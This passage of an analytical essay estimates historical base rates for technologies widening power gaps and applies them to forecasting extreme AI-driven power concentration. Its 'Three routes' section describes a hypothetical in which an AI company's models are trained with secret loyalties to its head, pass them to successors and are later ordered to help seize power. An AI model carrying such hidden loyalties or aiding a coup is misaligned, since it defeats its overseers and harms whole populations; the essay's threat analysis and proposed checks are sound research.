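for a group of n cases, where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0, every case counts in full. If ρ is 1, all the cases in a group give the same answer and the group counts as one case. In the trial, ρ was only 0.017, but with 32 patients per doctor this cut the effective sample from 128 to 84. The chance of detecting a real effect fell from the planned 80 percent to 61 percent.

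If the 12 decided technologies form one group with ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 12 ÷ 4.3, so they carry about as much information as 2.8 independent cases. Adding more cases of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 3.3 here. Even the inflated count of 36 gives an effective number of only 3.1.

Nobody knows the value of ρ for technologies. The twelve cases would be equivalent to 5.7 independent cases if ρ were 0.1, but only 1.8 if it were 0.5. The effective number also depends on which cases are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3 within a rivalry and zero across rivalries, the effective number is about 8. That is probably too high, since the same phones and weapons appear in several rivalries.

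To allow for dependence between the twelve cases, we can count them as 2.8 independent cases, of which 2.1 concentrated power, the same proportion as before. If we start from Laplace's assumption that all rates are equally likely, the estimated base rate is (2.1 + 1) ÷ (2.8 + 2), or 65 percent, and there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies between about 23 and 96 percent. Treating all twelve cases as independent would give a range of 46 to 91 percent. The adjustment also lowers the chance that technologies concentrate power more often than they equalize it, from about 95 percent to about 76 percent.

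This is only an approximation, because it treats every pair of cases as equally alike. It also assumes that the verdicts in the table are correct.

### A checklist of pitfalls

Each of these errors has already distorted, or could easily distort, the evidence on one of the cases.

- Choosing famous technologies: Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, left out improvements that armies tried and dropped.
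- Ignoring wars that nobody fought: a weak state that gave in to a better-armed neighbour is not among the 103 wars between states.
- Missing the losers: nineteenth-century armies crushed some revolts so completely that Lyall and Wilson's list of insurgencies cannot include them.
- Mistaking the era for the technology: armies acquired trucks and tanks in the same decades in which colonial rule collapsed.
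- Confusing the owner with the beneficiary: governments owned the armoured vehicles, but insurgents may have gained from them.
- Judging too early: in 1823 the musket seemed to have made Ngāpuhi dominant, and by 1835 the mainland tribes were roughly balanced again.
- Counting adoption without intensity: Ukraine had FPV drones in 2022, but a few thousand of them did not do what millions did later.
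- Coding freely: the same ceasefire counts as a government defeat, a draw or a government victory, depending on the dataset.

These errors push the base rate in different directions. Adding five failed technologies, for example, would lower the share of all cases that concentrated power from 9 of 17 to 9 of 22, or 41 percent, but the share among decided cases would stay at 75 percent. Adding the surrenders without a fight and the forgotten colonial massacres would mostly add cases in which the stronger side gained. Nobody has measured either group, so the net effect could go either way.

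The last item on the list is the hardest to avoid, because an analyst can make each choice in good faith. Scoring all five undecided cases as equalizing would make the share 53 percent, and scoring them all as concentrating would make it 82 percent. Most of the five allow either reading. The Gold Coast case, for example, counts as equalizing if scored at Asante's independence in 1701, but as concentrating if scored in 1750, after Asante had expanded.

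Analysts can limit this freedom by reporting results under other choices, as Sen and colleagues did when they gave old weapons less weight in Hariri and Wingender's index. But such checks cover only the alternatives someone thought to try.

### Is any class the right one?

The case for using base rates comes mainly from research on how badly people forecast without them. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics. The paper calls this the inside view and says it makes forecasts too optimistic. The outside view instead starts from what happened in similar cases.

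Kahneman's favourite illustration was a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the result.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the idea into a three-step procedure in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006): choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. Rail projects had cost 44.7 percent more than forecast on average, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The procedure avoids planners' optimism because they don't have to imagine how the project will go.

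The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project tested something similar on politics. In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, the project randomly assigned some volunteers to a short training course that taught them, among other things, to look for comparable past events. Each year, trained volunteers' forecasts were 6 to 12 percent more accurate than untrained volunteers'. In the final year, forecasts that volunteers explained by comparison classes were especially accurate. This is only a correlation, since volunteers chose which principles to use and may have used a comparison class mainly when a good one existed.

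The questions in these tests also differ from questions about the effects of technology. The tournament asked, for instance, whether Russia would test a certain kind of missile by a given date. Such events have many precedents, and the answer is clear within months. Flyvbjerg draws on hundreds of railways and bridges, while no decided class in the table above has more than twelve cases.

A philosophical objection is that any case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of the outcome differs between them. FPV drones, for example, are weapons, cheap weapons, consumer electronics and aircraft. This is called the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that it affects more than the theories that define probability as frequency, though people often regard it as a defect only of those. He argues that other accounts of probability either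 face a version of the problem or avoid it only by giving us little guidance about what to believe.

Hájek thinks it is a mistake to ask what the probability of an event really is, because a probability is always relative to some condition. The chance of concentration given that a technology is a weapon is one number, the chance given that it is cheap is another, and neither is the true one. Hájek concedes that it is still an open question which number a person should rely on.

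Sceptics conclude that if there is no correct class, each side of an argument can pick the one that suits it, which forecasters call reference class tennis. Someone who expects concentration can cite steam engines and software, and an opponent can answer with rifles and FPV drones. Some forecasters also propose a stricter test. If a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the class provides only an analogy, not a base rate. By that standard, the table above is a weak reference class for any technology unlike those in it.

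Defenders reasonably reply that participants in forecasting tournaments also had many classes to choose from, and those who looked for comparisons still tended to make better forecasts. The alternative is usually an unaided guess, so even a quite rough base rate can help. Kahneman made a modest version of this claim in McKinsey Quarterly, where he called the accuracy of the curriculum forecast "surely a fluke" but maintained that a properly chosen class shows "where the ballpark is".

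*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its estimates are accurate for young drivers, rural drivers and young rural drivers, and correct those that aren't. But the paper concedes that these methods can't settle an individual case. A forecast about one new technology is an individual case, and seventeen past cases are too few for an insurer's checks.

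Flyvbjerg says a reference class should be broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable. He also warns that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes without precedent. A narrower class is normally more relevant but less precise, though here the broad class was already imprecise. The three cases of rulers against subjects would give a 95 percent range of about 19 to 93 percent if they were independent, while the full set of twelve, with its correlations, gave 23 to 96 percent. A forecaster who cares about rulers and subjects therefore loses little precision by leaving out the other cases, such as the steam engines.

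The sceptics are right that nobody can prove one reference class correct, but this matters less if a forecaster reports estimates from several. The smoothed estimates above range from 50 to 80 percent. None of the selections favours equalization, so they differ in how strongly they support a forecast of concentration. This gives only a little protection against reference class tennis, because every estimate depends on the same seventeen verdicts and misses the same unrecorded cases.

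### A better dataset

Collecting cases can take days rather than years. Koller and Lovallo (2018) report in *Bias busters* that Kalev Sepp, a former officer in the US special forces, compiled 53 counterinsurgency conflicts resembling the war in Iraq in little more than 36 hours in 2004, and that he and his colleagues used them to advise on strategy. Lyall and Wilson's list of 286 insurgencies must have taken far longer. A quick list is good enough to challenge a plan that ignores history, but it can't show how often new technologies concentrate power, because its contents depend on which cases the compiler remembers.

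The first improvement would be to choose technologies without regard to their consequences. Historians could draw them at random from the records of army trials, which include rejected weapons, or from a list of every machine shown at a set of industrial exhibitions. Most of the technologies drawn would probably have made no noticeable difference to anyone's power. That result would be informative, because the present table contains no such case.

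Researchers should spread the sample across regions, periods and rivalries. Killip and colleagues show that extra groups add more information than extra members of the same group. If the correlation between cases in the same group (ρ) is again 0.3 and groups are unrelated, forty cases in two groups of twenty give about as much information as 6 independent cases, while forty cases in twenty pairs give about as much as 31. If the true rate is near 70 percent, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 independent cases, or roughly 105 cases in pairs.

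The second improvement is to write the coding rules before anyone looks at outcomes. The rules should specify how to measure which side was stronger, in which year, and how large a change counts as a difference. They should also specify a comparison, such as a similar contest that the technology had not yet reached. Each entry should record how much of the technology each side used, and "no difference" should be a separate verdict from "mixed" and "not enough evidence".

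Hariri and Wingender's data already include some of this. Where they could not find the year in which a country adopted a weapon, they recorded the earliest year in which it certainly had the weapon and the latest in which it certainly did not. Their documentation lists the sources for each country and technology, so others can check an entry. Their treatment of countries that never adopted a weapon shows why rules matter. Their world map of adoption speeds assumes a lag of 50 years for these countries, while their regression on the same subject leaves them out. Both choices are defensible, but they suit slightly different questions.

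Several people should code every case independently, ideally without knowing what result the project's leaders expect. How often they agree would show how much the base rate depends on judgement. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz found frequent errors in an established list of wars, which are easier to code than shifts in power. Where coders still disagree after discussing a case, the dataset should keep all their verdicts, so that anyone can recompute the base rate under each coder's reading and report the range.

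The last improvement is to score every case at the same fixed intervals, perhaps 5, 20 and 50 years after the technology entered the contest. Chenoweth's data on protest already use a fixed limit of one year after a campaign's peak. With several intervals, researchers could test whether weaker actors gain first and stronger ones recover later, by following the same technologies over time. Recent cases would have gaps, such as the 20-year score for FPV drones in Ukraine, which would stay blank until the 2040s.

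## Using the base rate to forecast power concentration from AI

Nobody has built that better dataset yet, so a forecaster using history to predict the effects of AI has seventeen cases and a base rate of roughly 65 percent, with a very wide margin of error. This is the rate at which new technologies widened the gap between stronger and weaker actors. The people most worried about AI are forecasting something much rarer, and they don't all define it the same way.

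### What counts as extreme

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets three conditions: AI must let one actor or a small group acquire great power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

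A clique that ran the world for ten years and then fell would fit Hadshar's description but not the stricter one. Neither description covers a dictator who controls a single country. The Khmer Rouge, one of Hadshar's examples of unchecked power, murdered about a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, but Vietnam's army then drove them from the capital within weeks.

The event used in the calculation later in this section is that, by 2056 and mainly because of AI, one actor or a very small group can make decisions for everyone else in the world without effective resistance.

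### Three routes

The most dramatic route is a seizure of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar analyse it in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which considers AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup. They name three risk factors: AI workers that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the most dangerous capabilities.

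In the secret version, the head of an AI company has its models train their successors to be loyal to that person and to pass the loyalty on. The company sells its models to the government and the army, and the head later orders them to seize power. Coups have always depended on people who could refuse, as Egypt's army refused to save Mubarak, but some have needed only a few people to act. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and coups that small succeed when the rest of the army does not intervene.

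In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes serious obstacles to a coup. He says an army would not hand all its drones and robots to one model. It would have hundreds of specialized systems from different suppliers, and people or weaker AIs would check the designs. The plotters would have to make all these systems controllable without anyone noticing. They would also need to be confident that their own AI would not turn on them.

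The second route is a runaway lead. The first developer to automate AI research might set off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each system helps to build a better one. If automation made research twelve times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to three years of progress at the old pace. Rivals would speed up too, but only once they had automated their own research. This pattern is closer to Hoffman's account of European gunpowder than to the spread of muskets in New Zealand.

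The leader would still have to turn a technical lead into power over other people. A country or company could do this by growing so fast that it ends up with nearly all of the world's output. According to Hadshar, it would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and not worry that its own factions might later copy the strategy. No country produces close to half of world output today.

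In the third route, power becomes concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people's labour is a valuable possession that nobody can take from them, and that AI could make it worthless. Governments that rely on oil revenue show what might follow. By Hadshar's figures, oil provides roughly 90 percent of state revenue in Equatorial Guinea and 70 percent in the Gulf states, where citizens have little say, but about 30 percent in democratic Norway. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before it found oil, or because it depends less on oil, and there are too few oil states to tell which. If the first explanation is right, established democracies could probably stay democratic despite AI. If the second is right, they may not, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

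Davidson, like von Knebel, makes the historical version of this argument. He told 80,000 Hours that industrialization rewarded countries with educated, free populations and that AI would reverse this. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, agrees that AI may destabilize democracies by dividing owners and highly skilled workers from everyone else, but thinks economic growth and governments' ability to respond may reduce this effect.

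Davidson puts more weight on power grabs, while Hadshar puts more on wealth and on what 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference, meaning people losing the ability to understand what is happening in time to stop it. Both expect these routes to reinforce one another, since a rich company can buy influence and a government that controls information can hide preparations for a coup.

### Existing forecasts

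Few people have estimated the probability of AI power concentration, and the existing estimates concern different events. The most direct is Davidson's, who told the AXRP podcast that there was a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, a figure he called "very made up". He thinks some of the necessary steps are likely, such as a few companies controlling superintelligent systems with few checks on their chief executives. He thinks it is less likely that someone with the opportunity would decide to do something as drastic as planting secret loyalties, or that the plan would work technically. If each of these two steps has a 40 percent chance, the chance of both is 16 percent, and uncertainty about the other steps lowers the total to about 10 percent. Davidson then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a company and a president could each attempt a coup.

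In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*, Davidson again put the chance of an American coup in the next 30 years at 10 percent, and said it would be about 2 percent without AI. In ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at around 50 percent. These guesses imply that even if the explosion happens, the chance of a coup is no more than about one in five.

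*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes only two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. In a scenario of rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert saw a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight large democracies would become authoritarian, and a 5 percent chance that at least three would.

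These two figures are surprisingly consistent. If each of the eight democracies independently had a 12 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be a 25 percent chance that at least two did so and a 6 percent chance that at least three did. The 12 percent figure is close to Davidson's 10 percent for the United States. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the experts counted backsliding from any cause, assumed rapid AI progress and looked only as far as 2040.

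Economists' forecasts about wealth are less dramatic. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists expect the richest tenth of American households to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues call this a large but precedented shift, since inequality was similar before the Second World War.

Foreign-policy specialists disagree about who will be able to build the best models. In spring 2026, Brandt and Segal surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and of partner institutes abroad for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Of the 362 respondents, 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, and 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens. Few chose the middle of the scale. Most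 respondents knew more about international relations than about AI, and those who expected concentration were not forecasting that anyone would rule the world.

### From a wider gap to rule over everyone

The base rate can't be compared directly with these forecasts because the table of seventeen cases records only the direction of each change, not its size. A technology that raised a strong state's share of victories from 60 to 65 percent would count as "concentrates", and so would one that let that state conquer every other state.

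Extreme concentration also requires stronger actors to gain in several rivalries at once. The smoothed estimates in the previous section gave a 60 percent chance that the next technology would favour stronger states over weaker ones, and a 60 percent chance that it would favour rulers over their subjects. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 36 percent, and even if both happened, the gaps might widen only slightly. They are probably linked, since a ruler who faces little resistance at home can spend more on the army, so the true chance of both is likely somewhat higher.

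The better historical evidence is that extreme global concentration of power has never happened. No state rules all the others after two centuries of industrial weapons, and no company earns as much as 1 percent of world income, even though machinery has mostly favoured large firms over the same period.

How reassuring is this? Let p be the chance that any one major technology leads to extreme concentration. If the technologies are independent, the chance that none of n technologies does so is (1 − p)^n. We can then find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, by asking when a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

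(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 29 weapons in Hariri and Wingender's earlier lists, the formula gives a bound of about 10 percent. But those weapons are far from independent trials, since a tank and an improved tank hardly count as two. If history since 1800 amounts to five independent trials, the bound rises to 45 percent. If it amounts to 2.8, the effective sample size estimated in the previous section for the decided cases, the bound is 66 percent.

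These are upper bounds, not estimates. If the true chance were one in a thousand, we would very probably still see no cases in the record. The record therefore rules out major technologies routinely putting one group in charge of everyone, but we can't tell from it whether the risk is tiny or substantial. The record also doesn't apply to single countries, where small groups have often taken complete control.

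### Who gains from AI so far

A forecaster can improve on the clean record by asking how AI differs from earlier technologies, starting with what is already visible.

Building the best models takes scarce equipment. Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of global AI computing capacity. Frontier models would therefore favour the strong by Orwell's reasoning, which was that weapons that are expensive or hard to make, such as battleships, do so.

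Anyone can download a copy of an open-weight model, and the best of these models are about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. That lead is much shorter than the one Ngāpuhi had in muskets.

That comparison covers only models that the public can use. According to 80,000 Hours, companies already deploy some models without releasing them. The gap between what anyone can download and what a few insiders can use may therefore be longer than three months, and outsiders can't easily measure it. Open-weight models also need computers to run on. A small country could download the same model as a large company but run only a thousandth as many copies, so it would have the technology without using enough of it to match the company.

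Evidence on individual users is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced improved very little, probably because the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents.

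*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports an experiment in Kenya that gave a random group of small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference to their businesses. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse, apparently because the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. The two studies probably differ because a support agent has a narrow task and an assistant that suggests the next reply, whereas a struggling shopkeeper has to judge which general advice fits the shop.

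Even the first result is less equalizing than it looks. If a beginner with an AI assistant can do nearly as well as a veteran, the veteran has less bargaining power. AI may narrow the gap among workers while widening the gap between workers and their employer, a split like the one Orwell expected from the atomic bomb.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* that companies investing more in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products. The growth was mostly among firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. But the data predate chatbots that any firm can rent by the month. At the time, a company that wanted AI usually had to hire specialists and supply its own data, and fixed costs like these favour large firms.

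AI use also varies between countries. According to Anthropic's 2025 figures, people in Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, and people in Nigeria used it about a fifth as much as predicted. The gap might be smaller for a popular Chinese or free model, but the pattern matches the one Comin and Mestieri found for earlier technologies.

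### A worked example

Odds make it easy to combine a starting point with several pieces of evidence. A chance of 1 in 31 is the same as odds of 1 to 30. For each feature of AI, the forecaster picks a likelihood ratio, which says how many times more common the feature would be among technologies that lead to extreme concentration than among those that do not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them:

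new odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

None of the 29 technologies led to extreme concentration, so Laplace's rule gives a starting probability of (0 + 1) ÷ (29 + 2), or 1 in 31. The ratios have to come from judgement because there are no past cases from which to calculate them. The table shows a moderate set, a set for a sceptic and a set for someone very worried.

| Feature of AI | Moderate | Sceptical | Worried |
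|---|---|---|---|
| The best models need scarce chips and huge data centres | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| AI could replace soldiers, officials and workers | 3 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Companies keep some models internal | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Open-weight models are about three months behind | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| AI is cheap to use and novices often gain | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All ratios multiplied | 2.7 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Chance of extreme concentration by 2056 | 8% | 2% | 40% |

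In the moderate column, odds of 1 to 30 become 2.7 to 30, a chance of about 8 percent. The calculation is useful for seeing which assumptions most affect the result, not as a measurement.

Most of the disagreement comes from the second row. Changing only that ratio in the moderate column, from 1.5 to 8, moves the answer from 4 to 19 percent. So the main question is whether powerful people have been restrained by their need for other people's cooperation. Two findings support a high ratio. Chinese police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and soldiers have ended several dictatorships by refusing orders. However, democracy spread in the late twentieth century even as great powers' armies shrank, which supports a low ratio. A defender of the high ratio can reply that those rulers still needed workers and taxpayers, and that AI could remove the need for all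 of them at once.

Multiplying ratios also assumes that each feature is separate evidence. The first and third rows overlap, because companies can keep their best models to themselves only while few others can afford to build equally good ones. Leaving out the third row lowers the moderate estimate from 8 to 6 percent.

The starting point matters just as much. Laplace's rule starts from fifty-fifty, which almost nobody believes about extreme concentration. With the moderate ratios, a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 leads to a forecast of 0.3 percent. Treating history as five trials instead of 29 raises the starting probability to 1 in 7 and the forecast to 31 percent. The forecast is higher with fewer trials only because more of Laplace's initial fifty-fifty remains, which is a poor reason to be more alarmed.

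Davidson's estimate of the chance of a coup rises from 2 percent without AI to 10 percent with it. This multiplies the odds by about 5.4, roughly twice the multiplier in the moderate column. A coup is a less demanding event than extreme concentration, since a coup in one country would not put anyone in charge of the world. A forecaster who accepts Davidson's 10 percent should therefore probably put extreme concentration below 8 percent, unless the other two routes to it add a lot to the probability.

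### Is history a guide at all?

Hadshar would object to starting the forecast from past technologies. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that extreme concentration through AI would go far beyond anything in history, and that the reason to expect it is that no earlier technology could do almost all human work. Hadshar also said that if AI stopped improving now, the worry would be about moderate concentration within the historical range. On this view, the seventeen cases are a bad guide to AI that could do almost all human work, though a fair one to today's AI.

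This is a reasonable position, and the table can represent it with a very large ratio in the second row, but the uncertainty remains. Without a reference class, the forecast depends entirely on a chain of imagined steps, like Davidson's two steps at 40 percent each. Kahneman's curriculum team showed how far wrong people can go when they reason only from the details of their own case. Vivid scenarios can mislead in either direction, because they make one path seem more likely than it is and leave out paths nobody has thought of.

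Garfinkel (2021) thinks history is a good guide but forecasters look at too little of it. In *Is democracy a fad?*, he argues that dictatorship was the standard form of government before modern times and that industrialization may have helped democracy spread. He thinks that if automation makes labour less valuable, elites will have less reason to accept democracy, and dictatorship will more likely than not become the norm again.

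Garfinkel's forecast is about rulers and subjects within states, and this is the rivalry for which a long view changes the picture most. Popular government looks like a trend over the past two centuries but an exception over the past five thousand years. However, the rise of democracy alongside industry is a single episode in which education, trade, wars and ideas all changed together, so it is weak evidence about what happens when one of them reverses. The long view also does not support a forecast of extreme global concentration, because the thousands of years of monarchy had many kings, each of whom had to worry about the others.

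In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view from Hadshar's and compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish advances in AI methods from product development and adoption, and argue that adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work and because safety rules delay it in the riskiest uses. If they are right, competitors and legislators will have time to respond, and AI belongs in the same reference class as motors and computers. They also warn that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would itself concentrate power.

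AI has improved very quickly since they wrote, but their argument is mainly about adoption, and the history of electric motors, which took about fifty years to spread through American factories, supports it. The argument applies less to a seizure of power, because a plotter needs AI only in the army and a few ministries. Militaries have also often adopted new technology faster than civilians, as the British navy did with copper sheathing. Hadshar worries that armies will adopt AI slowly for years and then very fast in a crisis, before they have learned how to check it.

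### Indicators that should move the forecast

A forecaster can decide in advance which observations would change the ratios and by how much, which makes it harder to explain away bad news later. Several of the observations below come from Davidson's list in The Cognitive Revolution.

- **The lag of open-weight models.** If they fell eighteen months behind, a ratio of 1.5 would be more reasonable than 0.5, and the moderate estimate would rise from 8 to 21 percent. The lag behind companies' internal models matters more than the lag behind public ones, so any disclosure about internal models is worth more than another benchmark score.
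- **Whom military and government AI obeys.** Systems that follow the law and need approval from several people before they use force would justify cutting the ratio in the second row from 3 to 1.5, which brings the estimate down to about 4 percent. Systems that answer to one person would justify raising it sharply. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours.
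- **Who can see how insiders use the strongest models.** Davidson suggests that legislatures, courts or other trusted bodies should know when a company or an executive uses AI to design weapons, even if the public does not. Independent tests for secret loyalties would belong here too.
- **Where governments get their money.** A rich democracy that came to draw well over 30 percent of its revenue from a few AI companies would be further into unknown territory than Norway is with oil.
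- **Shocks to the industry.** More than 60 percent of Brandt and Segal's respondents said that the nationalization of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate the ability to build frontier models. More than 65 percent said that a major open release, or a group of poorer countries pooling their computing power, would spread it. A war between the United States and China would concentrate it, in the view of 53 percent.
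- **The usual measures of democracy**, such as fair elections, a free press and the extent of surveillance. A decline should raise the forecast, but good scores are weak reassurance, because a government could replace most of its soldiers and officials with loyal machines before it cancelled a single election.
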